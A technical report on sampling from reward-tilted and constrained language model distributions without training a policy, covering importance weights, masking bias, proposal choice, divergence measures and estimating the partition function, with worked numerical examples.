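# Sampling from reward-tilted and constrained language model distributions without training a policy, and measuring the error

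## The target distribution and why it is hard to sample

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and its users often want a somewhat different distribution. They may want to keep the model's fluency but get only valid JSON, biographies of which half are about women, or answers that a reward model (a second network that scores responses) rates highly. We can define each of these target distributions by multiplying the model's probability of a text by a factor for how well the text meets the requirement. This formula fully specifies the target distribution but doesn't provide a way to sample from it.

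Such texts can be produced by fine-tuning or by sampling. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters until its output comes close to the target distribution. Sampling methods leave the parameters unchanged. They generate complete candidate texts from an available model, work out how over- or under-represented each candidate is relative to the target, and accept, reject or reweight it accordingly. Von Neumann described rejection sampling in 1951, but these methods need a source of candidates that already resembles the target, and for most of their history such sources were rare. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) argue that neural language models now supply good candidates for whole texts.

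### Score, partition function, target

A language model writes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, in view of the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text x = x₁x₂…xₙ is the product of these step probabilities:

a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · … · a(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The last token marks the end of the text. Since the probabilities at every step sum to one, their products sum to one over all complete texts, at least when generation has a maximum length. The model a is the base model. The notation omits the prompt, but everything here is conditional on it, so each prompt has its own ideal distribution and its own unknown constant.

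A score P(x) is a non-negative number for each text. Machine learning also calls such a function an energy-based model, after the physicists' habit of writing P(x) = exp(−E(x)), with E the energy. The sum of the scores over all texts is the partition function Z, and dividing by it gives the target:

p(x) = P(x)/Z, with Z = Σₓ P(x)

Computing the score P(x) of one text takes one pass of the base model and one call to the reward or the checker. Z is the sum of these scores over all texts, which is too many to add up: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. The ratio p(x)/p(x′) equals P(x)/P(x′), so we can tell without Z that one text should appear, say, three times as often as another. But Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman point out in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that knowing Z would not be enough to draw samples. We could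 then compute the exact probability of any given text, but we would still need a way to generate texts with the right frequency.

That is the job of the proposal q(x), the distribution from which the candidates come. Eikema and colleagues ask three things of it: one can draw texts from it, one can compute q(x) for any text, and q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is. A candidate's importance weight is

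w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

and the ratio that one would really like to know, p(x)/q(x), equals w(x)/Z. The weight is therefore right up to one constant that all texts share. Its average over candidates from q is exactly Z, which is what makes the constant possible to estimate. In the simplest case the proposal is the base model itself. If the score has the form a(x)b(x), the weight is then just b(x), and the model's token probabilities drop out of the calculation.

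### Three kinds of target

The simplest target is a hard filter. Let b(x) be 1 if the text meets some condition and 0 if it does not, and set

P(x) = a(x)b(x)

The target is the base model's distribution over acceptable texts, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Here Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model meets the condition. The condition may concern syntax, such as requiring a function call to conform to a JSON schema, or it may require a program to pass a unit test. Khalifa and colleagues call this a pointwise constraint because it applies to every text.

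Other wishes concern the collection and cannot apply to any single text. No biography is half about a woman. A distributional constraint fixes the average of some feature φ(x) under the target, for instance that φ(x) = 1, for "this biography is about a woman", should hold half the time. Many distributions satisfy such a requirement, and some of them are gibberish. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ask for the one closest to the base model, in the sense of the smallest KL divergence from it (a measure of difference, defined below), and show that exactly one solution exists. For purely distributional constraints it typically takes the form

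P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))

where λ holds one number per feature. The same theorem yields a(x)b(x) for pointwise constraints, so the hard filter too is the least change that does the job.

With a single yes-or-no feature, λ can be calculated directly. Suppose that 10 percent of the base model's biographies are about women and the desired share is 50 percent. The factor exp(λ) must turn odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, so it equals 9, and λ is about 2.2. With several overlapping features, λ can't be calculated this simply. Khalifa and colleagues draw a batch of texts from the base model, weight each by exp(λ·φ(x)), compute the weighted average of the features, and adjust λ by gradient descent until the squared difference between the averages and their desired values falls below 0.01. For one feature, that tolerance would still accept 41 percent when the desired share is 50. No sampler can correct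 this error, because it is in the target distribution itself.

The third target is the reward tilt. Given a reward r(x) and a positive number τ, the tilt temperature,

P(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/τ)

The target distribution is close to the base model when τ is large and favors high-reward texts more strongly as τ decreases. As τ approaches zero, only the texts with the highest reward keep any probability. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the distribution, because it multiplies every score by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are divided by Z.

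The exponential looks arbitrary until one asks which distribution would be best. Let μ be any distribution over texts, and value it by its expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the base model:

J(μ) = E_μ[r(x)] − τ·KL(μ‖a)

Here KL(μ‖a) is the mean under μ of log μ(x)/a(x). Pulling τ out front and gathering the logarithms gives

J(μ) = τ·E_μ[log(a(x) exp(r(x)/τ) / μ(x))]

The numerator is the score, that is, Z·p(x). So

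J(μ) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(μ‖p)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the tilt p is the unique maximizer of J. Its value is τ log Z, and any other distribution μ falls short by exactly τ·KL(μ‖p). J is also the standard objective for fine-tuning on human preferences, where τ is called the KL penalty coefficient and written β. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, therefore treat fine-tuning and selecting among sampled responses as two ways to reach the same distribution. They also note that the hard filter is a limiting case. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt approaches the base model conditioned on a correct answer as τ goes to zero.

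### Why choosing one token at a time misses the target

Applying the correction at every step generally samples from the wrong distribution. This method adjusts the next-token probabilities, rescales them to sum to one, and draws a token. It is a natural choice because the base model already generates text token by token. It takes little compute, and most deployed systems for structured output use it.

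*Metropolis—Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It combines two policies, which are language models tuned for different rewards, and scores each response by the geometric mean of the probabilities the two policies give it. (If each policy is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same base model and the same τ, this target is the reward tilt for the average of the two rewards.) A response has two tokens, each 0 or 1. Both policies choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After a 0, both choose the second token with equal probabilities. After a 1, one policy picks 0 with probability 0.9 and the other picks 1 with probability 0.9.

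Both policies assign the same probabilities to the first token, so the step-by-step rule leaves them unchanged and picks 1 with probability 5/8. The target gives each first token probability 1/2, because the scores of whole responses add up to the same total in each branch. The total is 3/8 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3/8 for responses that begin with 0, and 5/8 × 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8 for those that begin with 1. The policies' disagreement over the second token lowers the total for the branch that begins with 1, but the step-by-step rule picks the first token without accounting for it.

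The correct rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. To continue a prefix with the token y, one needs the total score of all complete texts that begin with the prefix and y. For scores of the form a(x)b(x) this comes to

p(y | prefix) ∝ a(y | prefix) · ψ(prefix, y)

where ψ is the average of b(x) over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text from there. With a hard filter, ψ is the probability that the base model will complete the text acceptably. With a reward tilt it is the expected value of exp(r(x)/τ). For the empty prefix it is Z itself, so anyone who could compute ψ everywhere would have the partition function as a by-product.

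Masking, the usual way to enforce a grammar, replaces ψ with a yes-or-no test. It removes the tokens after which no valid text is possible and treats the rest as equally likely to lead to valid text. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this causes a large error. A model writes five random bits, and the grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Each should have probability 1/17. Masking allows either first bit with equal probability but allows only zeros after a first 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

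Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking is exact only when ψ is the same for all allowed tokens. They also measured the error on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, using sets of valid texts small enough to list in full so that they could compute the target. The total variation distance between masked output and target (0 for identical distributions, 1 for disjoint ones) was between 0.17 and 0.68 on JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, and reached 0.996 on strings of nested brackets. The bracket result deserves some caution as a guide to practice because it is an extreme case, in which the unconstrained model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The JSON languages are tiny too, but even a distance of 0.17 is large for anyone who needs the output frequencies to match the target.

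Computing ψ exactly is generally impractical. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text will end in the word "love", which requires summing over roughly as many texts as there are sequences of that length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact computation is hard in general, even when the only condition is a fixed length. The proof constructs a model whose first m tokens give a random assignment of true and false to the m variables of a logical formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text; otherwise it writes one more token first. The probability of the shorter length is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, and counting those assignments is a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm. This worst-case result, which relies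 on a model built for the proof, rules out an efficient exact method that works for every model and constraint, but it leaves room for good approximations in particular cases.

Özgü and colleagues train a small network to approximate ψ from the state of the grammar's parser. They report a KL divergence from the target four to five times lower than under masking, averaged over their grammars, at no more than 1.25 times the running time. The remaining bias is still of unknown size for any new prompt. The methods in the rest of this report instead let the proposal finish its text, at which point the score is a plain number, and correct afterwards. The step-by-step rule is useful for this correction too, because Kurennoy and colleagues show that the product of its rescaling constants along a response is exactly the importance weight. In their example, the weight is 1 for the responses that begin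 with 0 and 0.6 for the others, and multiplying 3/8 and 5/8 by these weights restores the even split.

### A running example, and five measures of distance

How much correction a proposal needs depends on how far it is from the target. Several measures of this distance are in use because different samplers are sensitive to different kinds of mismatch. To illustrate them here and in later sections, suppose that the responses to a prompt fall into four kinds, and that all responses of the same kind have the same weight. The distances between p and q are then the same whether computed over the four kinds or over the individual responses.

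| Kind | Proposal q | Weight w | q × w | Target p | Ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.341 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.195 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.220 | 2.44 |
| D | 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.244 | 24.4 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.05, and dividing its entries by Z gives the target distribution. Kind D makes up 1% of the candidates but 25% of the target.

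One can read the table as a reward tilt with the base model as proposal, τ = 1 and rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights (0, 0.69, 1.61 and 3.91). The objective J is 0.32 for the base model and log 2.05 = 0.72 for the target. A system that always answered with kind D would get the highest reward, 3.91, but its KL penalty of log 100 = 4.61 would reduce J to −0.69, which is lower than the base model's value.

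| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (TVD) | ½ Σ \|p(x) − q(x)\| | 0.36 |
| KL(p‖q) | Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) | 0.72 nats |
| KL(q‖p) | Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) | 0.40 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | Σ q(x) (p(x)/q(x) − 1)² | 5.84 |
| Maximum ratio, R | largest p(x)/q(x) | 24.4 |

TVD is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. The difference is largest here for the event "kind C or D", which has probability 0.46 under the target and 0.10 under the proposal.

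KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The order of the arguments matters because the average is taken over texts from the first distribution. KL(p‖q) averages over the target's texts, and kind D contributes 0.78 nats while the other three kinds together subtract 0.05. KL(q‖p) averages over the proposal's texts, where D is rare and contributes only −0.03 nats. The difference is much larger for a sampler that returns A, B and C in the right proportions but never returns D. If s is the distribution of its output, KL(s‖p) is 0.28 nats, while KL(p‖s) is infinite. The shortfall of J is measured in the direction KL(s‖p), which can be small even when the sampler misses a quarter of the target entirely.

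The chi-squared divergence is the variance of p(x)/q(x) over candidates from q, and it governs the error of estimates that use importance weights. Squaring makes it far more sensitive to rare texts with large weights, so D accounts for 5.47 of the 5.84. All four measures are f-divergences, which have the form Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL(p‖q), −log t gives KL(q‖p), ½|t − 1| gives TVD and (t − 1)² gives chi-squared. The literature on these samplers includes some theorems about all f-divergences, which therefore apply to all four measures.

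The maximum ratio R does not belong to the family, because it depends only on the single most under-represented text. It can be infinite even when the two distributions are nearly the same. Eikema and colleagues use two Poisson distributions over counts, with mean 11 for the target and 10 for the proposal. The ratio at the count x is e⁻¹ · 1.1ˣ, which grows without limit, although KL(p‖q) is only about 0.05 nats. R is always finite if texts have bounded length and the proposal gives every text some probability. It may still be extremely large, and it cannot be determined from samples, because the proposal may almost never produce the text with the largest ratio. Even in the four-kind example, a batch of a hundred candidates has a 37 percent chance of containing no response of kind D, and the largest ratio in such a batch would be 2.4 instead of 24.4.

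## Choosing where candidates come from

The choice of proposal largely determines how many candidates a sampler needs. An ordinary language model meets all three requirements from the previous section: one can sample from it, one can compute the probability it gives any text, and the softmax function that produces its token probabilities never returns exactly zero. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that no amount of fine-tuning makes a text impossible if the original model could write it. That is a defect in a model that must never break a rule, but it means a fine-tuned model can also serve as a proposal.

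The second requirement is that one can compute q(x). A commercial interface that returns text without log-probabilities does not meet it, unless the probabilities cancel out of the weight. A model that reasons in hidden text before it answers does not either, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Defining the target over the reasoning and the answer together avoids the sum.

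A proposal should also be close to the target, and the options differ in how close they get. The table gives the weights for a target of the form a(x)b(x), where b(x) is either a yes-or-no filter or exp(r(x)/τ).

| Source of candidates | Importance weight | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | b(x) | None |
| Base model with a prompt | a(x)b(x) / a(x given the prompt) | Two passes of one model |
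| Fine-tuned model | a(x)b(x) / q(x) | Both models |
| Model built for another task | a(x)b(x) / q(x) | Both models, often with different tokenizers |
| Token-level constrained decoding | Product of the rescaling constants | Recorded during generation |

### The base model

With the base model as the proposal, the weight for a reward tilt is exp(r(x)/τ), so one needs only the texts and their rewards to compute it. If the reward has a known upper bound, so does the weight. For a hard filter, the weight is 0 or 1, and discarding the texts that fail gives exact samples from the target.

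Sampling from the model and keeping only the texts that meet a constraint can take many candidates. Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, and kept those that contained the string "amazing". About 0.23 percent of the model's texts do, so each accepted text takes 435 candidates on average. In their other test, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories continued a sad opening, and the final sentence had to be one that a classifier rated as joyful with probability above 0.98. One in 200 attempts succeeded. A strong reward tilt causes the same problem, but it is harder to see. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, the best text has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the worst, and a few candidates may have nearly all the weight.

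### Prompted and fine-tuned proposals

Putting a request in the prompt makes suitable texts more frequent without training. The prompt affects only the proposal, so computing the weight requires scoring each candidate twice with the same model, once with the prompt and once without it.

In 2021, Eikema and colleagues compared prompts with a fine-tuned model as proposals for sampling GPT-2 small texts that contain the word "Wikileaks". GPT-2 dates from 2019, but few later experiments compare the options so directly. It was not an instruction-following model, so the five prompts were contexts in which the word might come up: the word itself, the word three times over, "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:", a quiz clue about Julian Assange, and a line announcing the latest news. The fine-tuned proposal was a version of GPT-2 that Khalifa and colleagues had trained towards the same target. Eikema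 and colleagues drew a million texts from each source and applied quasi-rejection sampling, a method with an adjustable cap that trades accuracy for a higher acceptance rate (a later section explains it).

Filtering samples from the base model is exact but accepts only about one candidate in 10,000. Eikema's doctoral thesis, *A Sampling-Based Exploration of Neural Text Generation Models* (2026), reports higher acceptance rates from other sources. Some prompts raised the rate tenfold at a total variation distance of 0.3 from the target distribution, and a fine-tuned model raised it a hundredfold at a distance of 0.1.

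The gain from fine-tuning the proposal depends heavily on the accuracy required. In Eikema's more detailed figures, the fine-tuned proposal accepts about 10 percent of candidates at a distance of 0.3, 0.85 percent at 0.07, and 0.08 percent at 0.01. The base model's exact rate is closer to 0.015 percent when estimated carefully, so at a distance of 0.01 the fine-tuned proposal is only five or six times as efficient as plain filtering. At 0.3 it is several hundred times as efficient, but an error of that size means the frequency of some kind of text is off by 30 percentage points.

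Prompts did worse because they change more than the requested feature. Kim and colleagues kept only the prompted texts that contained "amazing" and compared them with exact samples. The word was spread fairly evenly through the exact samples but tended to come near the beginning of the prompted texts. The prompted texts were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.49 between the embeddings of two texts (numerical summaries of their content), against 0.37 for exact samples and for texts from a trained proposal. In the story task, prompted continuations turned cheerful too early and too abruptly. A filter that checks only for the word or the happy ending can't correct these differences. Importance weights can, but only by favoring the prompted texts that resemble ordinary ones, which may be scarce.

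Mixing sources limits how large the weights can get. Suppose each candidate comes from the prompted model with probability 0.9 and from the base model with probability 0.1. The proposal's probability for a text is then at least 0.1·a(x), so the weight cannot exceed 10·b(x), however badly the prompt fits. The mixture adds no scoring work, because the weight for a prompted candidate already requires both probabilities.

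### GUARD: a trained proposal and a filter

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, fine-tunes a model towards the target and uses it as the proposal, drawing texts until one passes the filter. The accepted text always meets the condition. GUARD doesn't apply importance weights, so its output is exact only if the fine-tuned model produces acceptable texts in the right relative frequencies.

A short calculation shows how the quality of the proposal affects both error and cost. Let q be the trained model, A the share of its texts that pass, and q′ the distribution of those that do. For any acceptable text, q′(x) = q(x)/A, and therefore

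log(p(x)/q(x)) = log(p(x)/q′(x)) − log A

Averaging over texts from the target gives

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q′) − log A

The term KL(p‖q′) is the error that remains in the output, and −log A is the logarithm of the number of candidates per accepted text. Neither can be negative, so each is at most KL(p‖q), and reducing KL(p‖q) lowers that bound. If the proposal is the base model, the error is zero and the whole divergence comes from −log A, which is log 435, or about 6.1 nats, for "amazing". Using a prompt instead gives a high acceptance rate but a large error.

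The proposal q can be trained by supervised fine-tuning or with the distributional policy gradient. Supervised fine-tuning collects acceptable texts from the base model and trains on them, but at an acceptance rate of 0.23 percent, 800,000 candidates supply only about 1,840 examples. The distributional policy gradient, which Khalifa and colleagues also used, draws texts from the current version of q and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its importance weight divided by a running estimate of Z. Training is slow at first because few texts have a weight above zero, and it speeds up as q improves. Kim and colleagues avoided the slow start by first fine-tuning on acceptable texts from a prompted model.

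In the "amazing" test, with a budget of 800,000 training samples, this raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, a factor of about 180. In the story test it rose from 0.005 to 0.306. Kim and colleagues' description of the result as almost preserving the ideal distribution is generous for the "amazing" test, where the remaining error KL(p‖q′) was 0.63 nats. For comparison, the uncorrected proposal in the four-kind example, which rarely produces kind D, is 0.72 nats from its target. Equal divergences can arise from very different mismatches, however. The trained model's texts closely matched the exact samples in diversity and in the position of the word, but 0.63 nats leaves room for substantial errors in unmeasured features.

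Adding weights reduces the error, but larger reductions require more candidates. Kim and colleagues applied quasi-rejection sampling to a deliberately poor proposal, which had an error of about 2 nats after filtering. They measured the error only through the position of "amazing", sorted into ten bins, which gives a lower bound on the full divergence. Halving the measured error took 1.36 times as many candidates as the plain filter, and cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as many.

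Kim and colleagues prove that better training can't make the correction unnecessary in general, unless P = NP. In their construction, a base model writes a logical formula followed by a proposed solution, and a filter checks the solution. An autoregressive model with exactly the target distribution would write only formulas that have solutions, so one could tell from its token probabilities whether any given formula has one. This worst-case result doesn't show how close training can come on ordinary text.

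Later work also trains proposals for use with the correction. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) starts from the exact next-token rule of the previous section, with its correction factor ψ. Earlier methods learned ψ as a separate network and ran it alongside the base model at every step. This paper trains one language model as the proposal and computes ψ as the ratio of its token probabilities to the base model's, so generation needs only one model. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) offers the same choice between a pretrained and a fine-tuned proposal, each with its own weights, for models that generate text by repeated denoising instead of from left to right.

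The 2025 paper names two ways to learn the proposal directly, the distributional policy gradient and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The first minimizes KL(p‖q), which heavily penalizes a proposal that neglects part of the target. The second minimizes KL(q‖p), which can stay small even when the proposal neglects part of the target, as the four-kind example showed. A model tuned in the usual way for human preferences may therefore produce highly rated texts and still be a poor proposal, because reweighting cannot restore a kind of answer that the model hardly ever gives.

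### Models built for another task

The proposal distribution doesn't have to come from the base model. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses a second language model to propose texts and corrects them with the same ratio of probabilities. Eikema and colleagues used translation software to generate paraphrases. They scored each candidate by its probability under GPT-2 if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to that of the original sentence, and gave it a score of zero otherwise. Sampling from GPT-2 alone would almost never produce a paraphrase of a given sentence, so they translated the sentence into German and then sampled English translations of the German.

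They fixed one German translation, found by beam search, before sampling any English. This keeps q(x) computable, because it is the probability that the second translation model assigns to the English text. If they had also sampled the German, q(x) would have been a sum over every possible German sentence.

At an acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the thesis reports an estimated total variation distance near zero for two of the three test sentences and above 0.4 for the third, a question about Doctor Who references in a song. An off-the-shelf proposal therefore has to be checked on each input. The accepted paraphrases included a garbled company name, an error that the similarity score did not filter out.

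### Recording the constants of token-level decoding

Masking and other step-by-step rules distort the distribution, but they make convenient proposals because the weights can be computed during generation. Suppose a grammar mask removes some tokens at each step, and let z be the total probability that the base model gives to the remaining tokens. Rescaling divides each remaining token's probability by z. The proposal probability q(x) of a complete valid text is therefore a(x) divided by the product of the z values from all steps, so the weight a(x)/q(x) is that product.

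In the five-bit example of the previous section, the mask never restricts strings that start with 1, so their weight is 1. After a first 0, the mask removes half of the probability at each of the four remaining steps, so 00000 has a weight of 1/16. Masking produces this string half of the time, so its weighted probability is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. Each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32 under masking and a weight of 1, so all 17 have the same weighted probability.

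Kurennoy and colleagues apply this to combining several policies. Each of their constants z lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the policies disagree more, because −log z is the weighted average of the KL divergences from the combined next-token distribution to each policy's own. The weight is known once the text ends, without another model call. But every policy has to run at every token, and all of them must use the same tokenizer and allow the same tokens at each step.

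Rejection sampling with a cap c on the weights accepts a share Z/c of the candidates. Masking keeps every weight at or below 1, so c can be 1, but the acceptance rate is then Z, the same as when filtering the base model directly. In the five-bit example, both methods accept 17 of every 32 candidates. Masking raises the acceptance rate when the weights of all valid texts share a small constant factor. For example, if every valid text must open with a brace and the base model opens with one only 1 percent of the time, every weight contains the factor 0.01. The cap can then be 0.01, which makes the acceptance rate a hundred times higher than with a cap of 1.

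A step-by-step rule may also use an estimate of how promising each continuation is. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls such an estimate a shaping function and proves that choosing tokens in proportion to it minimizes the variance of the weight update at each step. This choice is optimal only for each individual step, so the weights of finished texts can still vary widely if the estimate doesn't account for a difficulty that appears fifty tokens later.

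A crude rule for enforcing a constraint can leave the proposal as far from the target as the base model. Kim and colleagues let Gemma-2B write 29 tokens freely and, if "amazing" had not yet appeared, made it the thirtieth. Every output meets the condition, but the KL divergence from the target is 6.06 nats, almost the same as for the unmodified base model, because texts in which the word comes up naturally are as rare as before. More than 99 percent of outputs have the word attached to the end.

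### Truncation, length caps and mismatched probabilities

Most generation software can restrict each step to likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. Both give zero probability to any text that contains an excluded token. The share of probability lost this way grows with length. If the retained set held exactly 95 percent of the probability at every step, only 0.6 percent of hundred-token texts sampled from the base model would still be possible. The real share is usually higher, since at many steps one token has nearly all the probability, but it can still be small.

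No later correction recovers the missing texts. If S is the set that the proposal can reach, even an unlimited number of candidates leaves a total variation distance of 1 − p(S). This error cannot be detected from the weights. If truncation removes kind D in the four-kind example, the average weight settles at 1.55 instead of Z = 2.05, and every estimate that relies on it describes the target without D. The paraphrase experiment has this fault, as Eikema acknowledges in a footnote, because it kept only the 30 most probable tokens at each step of the translation. Its estimates of near-zero distance came from the truncated candidates, so they describe only the reachable part of the target.

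Kim and colleagues sampled from the full distribution for this reason. Another remedy is to define the truncated model as the base model, which is reasonable if the model will run that way in practice. The target then contains no unreachable texts, but a(x) has to include the truncation and rescaling at every step. Changing the sampling temperature is less harmful because every text remains possible. But it changes q(x), so the simple weight exp(r(x)/τ) is correct only if the target tilts the same temperature-adjusted model that generated the candidates.

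A length cap changes the target distribution. The figure of 0.23 percent for "amazing" holds for texts of 30 tokens, and a longer limit would give the word more chances to appear. Kurennoy and colleagues count texts that reach the cap as complete responses, which makes the base model a distribution over capped texts. Discarding those texts would instead condition the target on finishing within the cap. When the output must be valid JSON, cut-off objects have to be discarded, so the cap removes long objects from the output.

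Using two models also creates a tokenization problem. Kim and colleagues note that Gemma can write "amazing" as one token or as several pieces. The string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, but scoring software normally evaluates just one. If the proposal and the base model split strings differently, the weight is slightly wrong, by an amount that varies from text to text.

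Even with a single model, generation software and scoring software often return slightly different log-probabilities for the same text, because they add numbers in a different order or at different precision. A consistent difference of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which changes the weight by a factor of 2.7. Independent errors of 0.01 nats per token partly cancel, but still change a typical weight by more than a third at that length. Some programs also report log-probabilities computed before temperature and truncation are applied, which don't match the distribution that produced the text. A sensible test is to draw texts from the base model, score them as if they came from a separate proposal, and check that a(x)/q(x) stays close to 1. The issue does not arise when the base model is the actual proposal.

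## Estimating the partition function

A sampler can accept, reject or reweight candidates without knowing the partition function Z, because Z scales every weight by the same factor. We need Z to compute a text's probability under the target, the expected number of candidates per accepted sample, and how far the sampler's output distribution is from the target.

### The average weight

To estimate Z, draw N candidates x₁, …, x_N from the proposal and average their weights:

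Ẑ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

The expected value of one weight is

E_q[w(x)] = Σₓ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) = Σₓ P(x) = Z

as long as q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) is. An average of N weights has the same expected value, so Ẑ is unbiased for every N, even N = 1. As Eikema points out, it also converges to Z as N grows whether or not the weights have a finite variance.

Software has to do this calculation with logarithms. A text of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −2 has probability e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and the smallest positive number that standard double precision can hold is about e⁻⁷⁴⁵. So we compute ℓᵢ = log P(xᵢ) − log q(xᵢ) for each candidate, find the largest value m, and use

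log Ẑ = m + log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ − m) − log N

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum can't overflow, and any term that rounds to zero is too small to matter.

Since p(x)/q(x) equals w(x)/Z, the variance of a single weight is Z² times the chi-squared divergence χ². Averaging N independent weights divides this by N. The standard error of Ẑ, as a fraction of Z, is therefore

√(χ²/N)

In the four-kind example, χ² is 5.84, so 100 candidates give a relative error of 24 percent. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes 584 candidates, and reducing it to 1 percent takes 58,400.

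The proposal affects the error in the estimate of Z, but not Z itself. If a better proposal produced the four kinds with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights would be 1.17, 2, 4.5 and 5. Their average would still be 2.05, but χ² would fall to 0.46, and a hundred candidates would give an error of 7 percent.

Eikema's experiments with GPT-2 show the same effect on real text. About 150 of a million samples from the base model passed the "Wikileaks" filter, which puts the pass rate Z at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 8 percent. A million samples from the fine-tuned proposal gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with an error of 1 percent. The base model would have needed about 70 million samples for that precision. The two estimates agree within their errors. Comparing proposals is a useful check because two different models are less likely to undersample the same texts.

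### The logarithm is too low on average

Most formulas use log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is not itself unbiased. The logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z

To see the size of the bias, write Ẑ = Z(1 + δ), where δ has mean zero and variance χ²/N. For small δ, log(1 + δ) is approximately δ − δ²/2. Taking the average leaves

E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − χ²/(2N)

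For 100 candidates in the four-kind example, this formula gives a bias of −0.029 nats, close to the −0.027 obtained by summing over the possible batches. With 10 candidates, δ is no longer small, so the formula gives −0.29 while the real bias is about −0.16.

The bias is much smaller than the random error in a single estimate, which is about 0.24 nats at N = 100. The bias matters when we average many estimates of log Z, for instance over a thousand prompts, because averaging largely cancels the random errors but does not remove the bias.

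### When a kind never appears

The standard error can make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because the errors are far from symmetric. In the four-kind example, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many responses of the rare, heavily weighted kind D the batch contains.

| Responses of kind D among 100 candidates | Probability | Center of the estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.57 | −24% |
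| 1 | 37% | 2.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.53 | +24% |
| 3 | 6% | 3.02 | +47% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 3.50 or higher | +71% or more |

A batch without D consists of A, B and C, whose average weight is (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.45)/0.99 = 1.57. The estimate is unbiased only because overestimates in other batches offset these underestimates, which doesn't help someone who runs a single batch.

It takes 299 candidates to have a 95 percent chance of seeing kind D at least once. If a kind of text doesn't appear among N candidates, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability under the proposal is below about 3/N, which is 3 percent for 100 candidates. If weights can be as high as 50, an unseen kind could add as much as 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 to Z, which is almost as large as the estimate from the batch.

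In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the extreme case, estimating the probability of a single rare event. If that probability is well below 1/N, the average of N samples is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton tested alternatives on transformers with one, two and four layers, estimating how often random inputs would make the model output a particular token. These probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could make 65,536 model calls, and Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities from about 4 billion random inputs.

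Importance sampling did best. One version drew inputs from a distribution tilted toward those with a high score for the token, then used weights to correct for the tilt. The other approach, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail, also beat plain sampling. Importance sampling fails when it can't find inputs that produce the token. Extrapolation avoids that search but relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail. The models were tiny and the inputs were mostly random strings of tokens, so the ranking may not hold for full-size models and whole responses.

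### Error bars from the same weights

The usual estimate of the standard error of Ẑ is the standard deviation of the N weights divided by √N. In a batch without kind D, the weights have a standard deviation of 1.16, so the estimate is 0.12. An interval of two estimated standard errors on each side of Ẑ runs from 1.33 to 1.80 and excludes the true value of 2.05. The true standard error is 0.50. The estimate is too small because the batch lacks the heaviest responses, which make the weights vary so much.

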